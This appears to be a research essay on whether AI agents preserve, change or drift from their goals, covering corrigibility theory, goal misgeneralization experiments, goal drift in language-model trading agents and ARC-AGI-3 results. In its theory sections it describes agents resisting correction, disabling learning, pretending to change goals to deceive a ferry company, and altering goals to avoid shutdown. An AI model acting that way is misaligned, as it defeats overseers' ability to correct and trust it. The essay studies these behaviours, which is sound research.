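|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |

The realistic robot does not change its goal. The ignorant robot is indifferent to whether its goal changes, so it might damage it by accident. The hedonistic robot immediately gives the command to change its goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If a realistic agent modifies itself, the modified agent will keep choosing the actions that are best by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had already reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but only for agents that modify themselves only if they expect to gain by it, a condition that Everitt and colleagues remove.

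They admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original goal, since they are defined to pursue it. The more informative result is that, to preserve its goal, an agent must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goal. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it.

A realistic agent may also preserve things its designers would like to change. The robot that learned to head for green signs would resist correction, because a corrected robot would visit fewer green signs. If designers want an agent's utility function to improve as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to switch the learning off. It may also stop exploring. Designers might make the robot try an unfamiliar road now and then to find out when a better one opens. If the robot expects these trips to delay the medicine,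 it has a reason to remove the instruction, which would make it slower to adapt when the roads change.

### The timing problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to your ends. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it has.

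In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. There is no cake on Monday while she still has the goal, and by the time she declines the cake on Tuesday, she no longer has it. So there seems to be no time at which she is irrational.

On a common view, instrumental rationality rules out keeping a goal while refusing the means you believe it requires, but it doesn't determine whether you should take the means or give up the goal. If you intend to be fit and believe that you must exercise to be fit, you can avoid inconsistency by exercising or by giving up the intention.

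The obvious reply is that Ronya made her choice on Monday, while she still had the goal. A critic argues this in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means to it.

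Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this. They answer that an agent that abandons a goal fails to achieve it only later, when it no longer has the goal. The critic responds that being irrational isn't the same as failing, which seems right. The courier robot makes a bad choice if it sets off with an empty battery, even if a passing van happens to tow it to the clinic and it achieves its goal. And if it plans well but a flood stops it, it has failed without being irrational.

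The disagreement is about whether refusing cake still counts as a failure after Ronya drops her goal. Petr, another participant, restates the goal as minimising the number of times someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. By that measure, keeping the goal leads to no failures and dropping it leads to at least one. Southan replies that both options lead to none, because once Ronya has dropped the goal, a refused cake is not a failure by any goal she still has.

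Some goals work the way Southan describes. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a desire can be conditional on its own persistence. You may want to swim tonight only if you still want to then, in which case you lose nothing if the desire goes away. But many goals have no such condition. Marian's goal, as the critic describes it, is that the wall be blue, and the robot's is that the medicine reach the clinic. An agent chooses actions for their expected effect on its goal, and dropping an unconditional goal usually makes it much less likely to be achieved.

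Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. He says he is not predicting what any agent will do, and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals. His argument therefore does little to weaken the prediction that an agent like the courier robot would guard its goal. It does show that instrumental rationality alone can't imply goal preservation for every possible final goal.

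### Goals that an agent would neither guard nor tamper with

Designers who want to be able to correct an agent might try to make it less committed to its goal. One participant in the discussion says that people have tried to describe such agents mathematically but have not yet found a satisfactory description. Judging each moment by whatever goal the agent has at that moment does not work, because the agent becomes hedonistic and will give itself an easy goal.

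*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers definitions intended to avoid both problems. A corrigible goal gives the agent no reason to block proper updates to its goal. A corrigible goal is also interruptible if the possibility of an update through the designated channel never changes which actions are best. A robot with an interruptible goal wouldn't rush its morning round just because the technician might come in the afternoon.

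The paper tests for tampering by limiting what the robot can gain from altering its goal. Suppose a goal gives a value of 10 to a future in which the robot has altered its goal, and 6 to the same future with the goal unaltered. The test lowers the 10 to 6 and checks whether the best actions change. If they do, the robot had been aiming for the alteration, so the goal gives it a reason to tamper. The definitions also cover agents that the robot might build, since it could otherwise accept correction itself but build a helper that resists it.

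### Changing a goal in order to serve it

The argument for goal preservation assumes that changing a goal affects outcomes only through the agent's own later behaviour. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines cases in which other agents can observe the goal and respond to it.

Suppose the courier robot can deliver 20 vials a month by road. A ferry company offers it free passage if its final goal gives the company's parcels as much weight as the medicine. With the ferry, the robot could deliver 30 vials a month even after spending time on the parcels. A promise to carry the parcels wouldn't be enough, because a robot that cared only about medicine would leave them on the dock once it had its ferry pass. The company knows this, so it insists on inspecting the robot's code. Judged by its present goal, the robot should change that goal, because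 it would then deliver 30 vials a month instead of 20.

It might instead pretend to change. Suppose that this would bring 50 vials if the company never found out and 5 if it did. If the chance of discovery is $d$, pretending is worth

$$50(1-d) + 5d = 50 - 45d$$

This is less than 30 when $d$ is above about 0.44. Above that level, the robot does better to change its goal sincerely.

Miller and colleagues say that an agent should change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its present one better. They think that in most cases the agent must also care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. In their example, an AI that wants only paperclips changes its goal to give half the weight to its programmers' wishes, so that they won't turn it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips,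 it no longer wants to. To protect its new goal, it even searches its own code for a hidden switch that would restore the old one.

Threats can have a similar effect. Häggström describes a paperclip-maximising AI held captive by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the prisoner and any paperclips it comes across. If the prisoner adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the captor will make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The prisoner changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. An agent that expected such threats might first change itself so that it would never give in, and make sure that everyone knew.

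Omohundro had allowed for this kind of case in 2008, noting that an agent might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its goal. His reasoning still holds in these cases, because the agent always judges the change by its present goal. But the same reasoning can lead an agent to give that goal up.

The robot would not need to change its goal if it could keep promises the way McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to a plan. It could agree to carry the parcels and then carry them because it had agreed. The company would still need some way to tell that the robot was resolute, which might be harder than reading its final goal.

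### Would intelligence lead an agent to question its goals?

In these cases the agent thinks about its goal only to work out how to achieve it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a truly intelligent agent would also ask whether its goal was any good. They were criticizing an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

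Müller and Cannon claim that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means general intelligence, which covers everything that people can think about, including goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal you have. An AI with general intelligence could think about ethics, so they see no reason to assume that it would never question a destructive goal.

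Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. The people they criticise readily imagine it thinking that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but not that killing everyone would be bad or that it is better to keep a promise. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

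Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider all of these thoughts without accepting every one. Part of being intelligent is rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad as long as the number of wins stays the same, and the claim that it would be bad is false. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the AI can agree that killing everyone would be bad and still not care.

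To judge whether another goal would be better, the AI also needs a standard for comparing them. Häggström holds that it would use its present goal, which is Omohundro's argument again. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an AI couldn't rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal would have been different all along, something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

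This answer has the same weakness as the similar defence of Hume, since it could be used to explain any change of goal. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this sort are possible.

He also says he could be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. Even if they do, people might not like the result, because the true morality might favour replacing us with something happier.

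Häggström suggests thinking of an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals over time. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, the agent's goal can settle almost anywhere in that space. If every intelligent agent must come to follow moral truth, the goal always settles in the same place. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of stable goals, and which one an agent reached would depend on the goal it started with.

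In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung doubts that even a compelling moral truth would help. Strong moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Suppose a machine writes excellent papers on why killing is wrong and then kills everyone. According to Dung, strong internalism doesn't rule this out. It implies only that the machine never sincerely judged that killing was wrong, which wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

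People seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations for why an AI might not. One is that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers sometimes starve for a cause. The other is that training may fix an AI's goals separately from its ability to reason. Engineers can train systems to be good at maximising almost any reward. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because doing so earned points.

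These systems are good evidence that an agent can play a game well without having sensible aims, but weaker evidence about what a broadly intelligent agent would want. Dung leaves open whether designers could train a system to handle a wide range of real tasks with an arbitrary reward. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to make an agent generally intelligent without also making it somewhat responsive to moral considerations. Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it, but if Railton is right, some combinations of ability and goals would still be less likely than others.

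### Does an agent need one fixed goal?

Most of this debate assumes that the agent has one definite final goal. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum debate about Müller and Cannon's paper, a commenter says that humans instead have many desires, which come from instincts and can contradict each other depending on how people think about a situation. In the commenter's view, people reason about ethics by weighing some of these desires against others. The commenter doubts that this can create a completely new desire.

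Even so, it can change what a person pursues. Suppose the courier robot has three final goals: helping patients, obeying the dispatcher and finishing its deliveries. These never conflicted during training, but now the dispatcher orders it to deliver a medicine that, according to a hospital notice, will harm the patient. The robot has to decide how much each goal matters, and its present goals don't settle how to weigh them against each other. According to the argument for goal preservation, an agent should judge changes to its goals by its present standards, but this doesn't settle what it should do where those standards are incomplete.

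Agents built on language models may be in this position. Usually no line of their code states a final goal. Training on text and human feedback leaves them with tendencies to act in certain ways, and they receive instructions in ordinary language. To act on an instruction such as "be helpful", an agent has to interpret it. If it can reason about almost anything, it can presumably also reason about what it is ultimately trying to do, and it might reach a conclusion that its makers never intended. Its makers might slow this down by training it not to dwell on such questions, but that would be hard to combine with training it to think carefully about difficult tasks.

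Such an agent might say it had discovered what its goal always was, although an observer might say its goal had changed. If its earlier tendencies fitted several goals equally well, there may be no fact about which description is right. The difference matters less once the agent reaches a stable conclusion about its goal, because it would then have the usual reason to protect that goal. An agent could therefore be easy to correct early on and much harder to correct later.

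This possibility depends on how much an agent's conclusions about its goals affect what it does. A person can decide after long reflection that they value health above everything else, and still smoke.

### People whose values will change

People often know in advance that a choice will change what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her most vivid example is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say they love it, but you can't know what it is like until you become one, and afterwards you will have different tastes. Paul thinks having a first child is similar in both respects.

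She distinguishes two ways an experience can transform you. It can teach you something you could not have learned otherwise, as a first taste of durian does. It can also change your deepest preferences. Decision theory has trouble with choices that lead to both kinds of change, such as becoming a parent. You can't assign a value to being a parent if you can't imagine what it will be like for you, much as the courier robot had no utility for frozen medicine until it learned that medicine could freeze. Even if you could assign one, you would have to decide whether to use your current values or your later ones.

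Paul suggests that you can instead choose by asking whether you want to discover what the new life and the new preferences will be like. Critics reply that you could rely on what other parents report and treat your future satisfaction as an ordinary uncertainty. Paul worries that you would then be basing one of the most personal decisions of your life on statistics about strangers. These reports also leave open whose values you should use, because parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by values they acquired by having them.

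Richard Pettigrew takes up that question in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that you value each option by a weighted average of the values that your past, present and future selves give it. If $w$ stands for the weights, which add up to 1,

$$V(\text{option}) = w_{\text{past}}U_{\text{past}} + w_{\text{now}}U_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{future}}U_{\text{future}}$$

The future self in the formula is the one you would become if you took that option.

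Suppose a violinist is choosing between touring with an orchestra and teaching in a village school. She has always wanted to tour, but expects to tire of it, and she expects that teaching would make her care about teaching. On a scale from 0 to 10, the values are:

| | Her past self | Her present self | The self she would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Touring** | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **Teaching** | 3 | 4 | 9 |

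If only her present values count, as they would for an agent that preserves its goals, she should tour, which scores 7 to teaching's 4. Touring still scores higher, by 6.4 to 5.8, if she gives her past self a weight of 0.2 and her present and future selves 0.4 each. With weights of 0.1 for her past self, 0.3 for her present self and 0.6 for her future self, teaching scores higher, by 6.9 to 5.9. If the weight on her past self stays at 0.1, she should teach once the weight on her future self is above about 0.46.

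The formula doesn't determine the weights. There are reasons to give every self some weight. A past self may have practised for years so that the present one could tour, and a future self will have to live with the choice. But two reasonable people with the violinist's values could weigh these reasons differently and make opposite decisions.

The calculation also needs a common scale for values held at different times. If the future teacher gives a 9 with no more enthusiasm than the present violinist gives a 5, averaging the two scores is misleading. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare how much two people would gain from a policy. Memory helps a little when the comparison is with a past self, but not when it is with a future one.

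Giving weight to future values is also risky, as the hedonistic agent illustrates. Suppose the violinist could take a pill that would make her perfectly content to sit in an empty room. Her past and present selves value that life at 0, and her future self would value it at 10. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on her past, present and future values, the pill scores 6.0, which is higher than touring and lower only than teaching. She could refuse to count values that come from a pill, but she would then be using her present values to decide which future ones deserve weight.

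## How do present AI agents behave when circumstances change?

The violinist can at least say what she values now, but the makers of an AI system trained with rewards may not find out what goal it has learned until conditions change.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

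During training, running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward, so the rewards didn't favor learning either goal over the other. Running right was apparently easier to learn. These agents made the same mistake as the imaginary courier robot that heads for green signs.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava, because it did not seek the coin and kept moving right past it. Someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin but often failing.

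More varied training helped. When Langosco and his co-authors placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go after it. The problem was harder to fix in a maze where a mouse had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. New agents trained with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner still used location as a shortcut unless the region was quite large.

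The CoinRun agent's goal is hard to state exactly because no single goal describes both its actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no clear difference. If the actor had shared this preference, it would have stopped at the wall even when the researchers made the wall passable. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it got there.

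Another agent seemed to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

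Some changes have no obviously correct response. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It could not have learned from its training whether its designers meant it to look for the colour or the shape.

### Telling the two failures apart

Mikulik had no measure of whether an agent had lost its ability or its goal. Langosco and colleagues propose one that compares two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$. The path may come from an agent pursuing some goal $R$, or from a device that follows a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to whatever is in front of it:

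$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the agent earns little reward and the first number is larger, it has kept its ability but is pursuing the wrong goal.

They tested the method on scripted paths through a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had made them. For paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore works when someone can list every possible goal, but in a large environment the calculations become unmanageable, so it is not yet a practical test for a complex system.

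### Examples that nobody built on purpose

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers altered the games to bring it out. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give five more examples, three that they designed by hand and two that they found in existing systems.

One existing agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order without knowing the order in advance. During training it had a partner that always went the right way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that went the wrong way, the agent kept following and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own rewards. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. This hurt its score less, because an agent that does nothing usually scores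 0 or 1 in this game, whereas one that follows the wrong partner scores well below zero.

A language model can pick up the wrong goal from a few examples in its prompt. Shah et al. gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values.

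An agent's own improvement can also cause the change in circumstances that makes it fail. In another of the examples, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its rewards. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

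In another example, more varied training also fixed the failure. An agent trained in short games, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after it had destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained in games four times as long did not. But designers can only apply a fix like this if they know which feature to vary. Moving the coin in 2% of levels is easy once you know that its position matters, but it is harder to correct for a green sign that nobody has noticed.

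### Keeping a goal over a long task

People usually give language-model agents their goals in words, which removes some of this ambiguity. An agent may still move away from its goal during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In each simulated quarter, the model sees the latest prices and buys or sells stocks. The researchers instruct it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks come in two groups, one for each goal, so the model can't serve both.

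The researchers then pressure the model with news about the fund's troubles or its rivals' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and staff, and distracting technical questions. If the model starts to buy the wrong stocks, they show it news praising the fund's strategy. None of the messages contain an instruction to change its goal.

To measure drift, the researchers first run the model without pressure and record the share of its available money that it puts into the right stocks, $\phi_b$. They then find the same share under test conditions, $\phi_e$:

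$$\text{drift} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

Drift is 0.2 if the share falls from 80% to 60%, and counts as zero if the share rises. A second score measures drift through inaction, which is the failure to sell stocks that no longer serve the goal.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most from the profit goal. Adding a reminder that the stated goal was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

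Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A human manager who kept receiving emails about pollution might well think the fund's owners cared about more than profit. Messages also worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. The score doesn't distinguish a model that has lost its goal from one that has used new information to interpret a loose instruction. Drift under the stricter prompt is better evidence of a failure, because that prompt leaves less room for interpretation.

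A harder test checked whether language models would pursue an intermediate goal for too long, like the agent that collected too many keys. The model was instructed to minimise emissions, but to pursue profits first until the fund had grown to a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached this size and switch to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. Every model was worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

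How far back the instructions are in the text seems to explain only part of a model's failure to switch back. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the original messages to the model but replaced its replies with random strings. The more of these replies the model had in its record, the worse it did afterwards. This suggests that models continue whatever pattern they find in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant.

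A language model may form something like a habit within a single task. A model that has bought profitable stocks for 16 quarters may keep buying them after being told to stop, much as rats that had pressed a lever 500 times kept pressing it for food they no longer wanted.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models through the same trading simulation, using an even more explicit prompt. They measured drift from what the model held at each step:

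$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in right stocks} - \text{money in wrong stocks}}{\text{total money}}$$

A fund with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, and a fund entirely in the right stocks scores 0. A model that corrects its mistakes can therefore get back to 0 on this score. The earlier score added up a model's purchases over time, so old mistakes still counted.

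Under pressure alone, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then took the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had each newer model carry on from there for ten more steps. In a further test, a model pursued profits for 15 steps, after which the researchers rewrote its original instructions to say that the goal was to cut emissions. The results varied a great deal:

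| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After its own goal was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the right goal | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out | Mostly switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Switched |
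| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Failed to switch |

The earlier work on pattern-following offers an explanation. When a model faces pressure from the first step, its record fills up with its own correct trades, so copying them keeps it on course and looks the same as pursuing the goal. When a model takes over from a weaker one, the record is full of wrong trades, and the model has to break the pattern to follow its instructions. The pressure test could not reveal which models were able to do this. Menon and his co-authors did not test this explanation directly on the newer models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown a hint of the effect in the 2025 experiments. When it had to switch back from profits to emissions, it always bought the right stocks if the record was its own, but not always if the record was GPT-4o mini's.

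Another possible explanation for drift is that models give more weight to the latest instruction than to the original one. One test gave each model a goal in its main instructions and the opposite goal in the next message. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following its main instructions in this test, but it drifted badly after the takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the later message, but they adapted well when their main instructions changed. How well a model follows its main instructions therefore predicts little about how much it drifts.

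Some models understood the goal but carried out only half of it. In a version of the task where the goal changed midway, they put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, although their instructions were to use the whole budget. GPT-5-mini also made mistakes like this under a vaguer prompt, but not under one that explicitly counted the stocks it already held as part of the budget.

The takeover results come from one simulation and, in the main test, from a single drifting record, so they may not carry over to other tasks. In a second, simpler simulation, models ordered the queue in an emergency room, and most recovered well after a takeover. But low drift isn't always good. The models had orders to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. A model with a perfect score sent insured patients ahead of critically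 ill ones who had a 20% chance of dying at each step.

Handovers like these are likely to be common. If a company updates the courier robot's software halfway through a shift, the new software may start with a log of the old software delivering to the garden centre all morning. Testing the new software with an empty log would not show how it behaves after such a handover.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

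The trading agents were given a goal, but in the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player has to work out what to aim for. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win.

The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas, like the idea that objects persist and can block each other. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To make sure that luck wasn't enough to pass the later levels, the designers checked that a program pressing random keys for a million steps never completed one.

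A player has to explore, build a model of the game, work out the goal, and then plan and carry out a solution. The score depends on how many actions this takes, so trying everything earns a poor score even if it eventually works. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

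People can solve all the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

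In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two very different scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same, but the harness, which is the program that connects the model to the game, was different. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

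| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra with no reasoning effort on the second harness beat Astra with maximum effort on the first by 34 points, as the technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also warns against the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

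With the Standard harness, the model faces a small frame problem, because early in a game it has to decide which facts to write down before it knows which ones will matter, and it may lose anything it leaves out. With the Provider Adapter, it has much less need to choose. The higher score better shows what Astra can do with its maker's own tools, while the lower one better shows how well it can pick out what is worth remembering. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it.

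With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize was surprised to find that once a leading model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. The action counts don't reflect the cost of computing, which was $17,000 to $50,000 per run of the whole test.

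Astra's notes also partly show how it adapted. It developed a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the steps it still had to take. In a separate experiment, where it could write and run its own programs, it wrote one to find its way through a maze with guards. It then added rules for combat and patrols, and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote its model down and used it to plan, whereas the theorems about world models don't establish whether an agent uses the model that an observer could extract from its choices.

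These results make it hard to claim that present AI systems can only repeat what they learned in training. But the games are easier than the real world in some ways. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and nothing moves while the player is thinking. Each game also has a definite way to win, so the player has to discover an existing goal rather than decide what is worth pursuing. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

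Practice on similar games could also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that earlier models had probably trained on many puzzles like those in ARC Prize's previous tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, named the right colours in a puzzle given only as numbers, without being told which colour each number stood for. ARC Prize reports no such sign for Astra and keeps the test games private. But the public games share their format, so an agent that has practised on those may find the private ones more familiar than a person does.

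### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can conclude about how an agent that has done well in every test will choose in new conditions. They generously assume that the observer has unlimited records from one environment, including the results of every choice open to the agent, and knows what the agent is trying to achieve. They also assume that the agent knows the effects of its choices in that environment and always picks the best one according to its world model.

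Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure affects the disease, and 40 out of every 100 patients have good blood pressure. These are the numbers of patients who recover:

| | If all 100 get A | If all 100 get B |
|---|---|---|
| **40 patients with good blood pressure** | 20 | 40 |
| **60 patients with poor blood pressure** | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 |

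The AI prefers B. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. B looks like the obvious choice because it cured all the patients with good blood pressure, while A cured only half of such patients.

But nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 patients when a drug corrects their blood pressure. They may respond differently from the first 40, because whatever gave them poor blood pressure, such as a lack of exercise, may also affect the disease. Anywhere from 0 to 60 of them could recover with each treatment. In total, A could cure between 20 and 80 patients, and B between 40 and 100, so B could cure anywhere from 40 fewer patients than A to 80 more.

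The AI has seen only the same cases, so its world model could imply any difference in this range. In one model that fits the table exactly, B would cure 80 patients and A would cure 20. In another that also fits, B would cure 40 and A would cure 80. An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients and an AI with the second would choose A, even though their past behaviour is identical.

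In a case like this, with two treatments and no other information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the AI will choose B only if

$$P_B(\text{good pressure, recovers}) - P_A(\text{good pressure, recovers}) - P(\text{poor pressure}) > 0$$

In the example this is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the observer can't be sure. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 patients started with good blood pressure, and that B cured 80 of them and A cured 20. The sum would be 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Even if A cured all of the other ten and B cured none, B would still be better, so the AI would choose it. Prediction is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

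Bellot and colleagues prove that if all anyone knows is that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can rule out nothing from past behaviour, however much of it they have seen. Knowing something about the new patients can help, as can records from several environments. The observer could learn much more using the theorem by Richens and Everitt, but it requires choices made under a very large set of interventions rather than records from a single environment.

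The observer may also be wrong about the goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases that the doctors count as healthy. This weakens the guarantee about B. The AI could now expect B to produce up to 64 fewer successes per 100 patients than A by its own standard, compared with up to 40 fewer before. If the observer has no idea how the two standards are related, past behaviour places no limit on the AI's preference. For example, a perfect record on 100,000 levels could not show whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin, because the coin was always in the same place.

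The choice of conditions therefore matters more than the number of trials when testing agents before release. Running the pressure tests on the trading agents for more quarters might not have shown which models would copy a weaker agent's mistakes, but one test that started from a bad record did. If developers expect users to hand an agent a half-finished task or give it a new tool, they should test it with those changes.

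Developers can also use evidence that the theorem leaves out, such as the system's internal workings or what they know about causes. For example, a doctor may have good reason to think that the 60 patients would respond like the others once a drug had corrected their blood pressure, which would settle the choice in favour of B.

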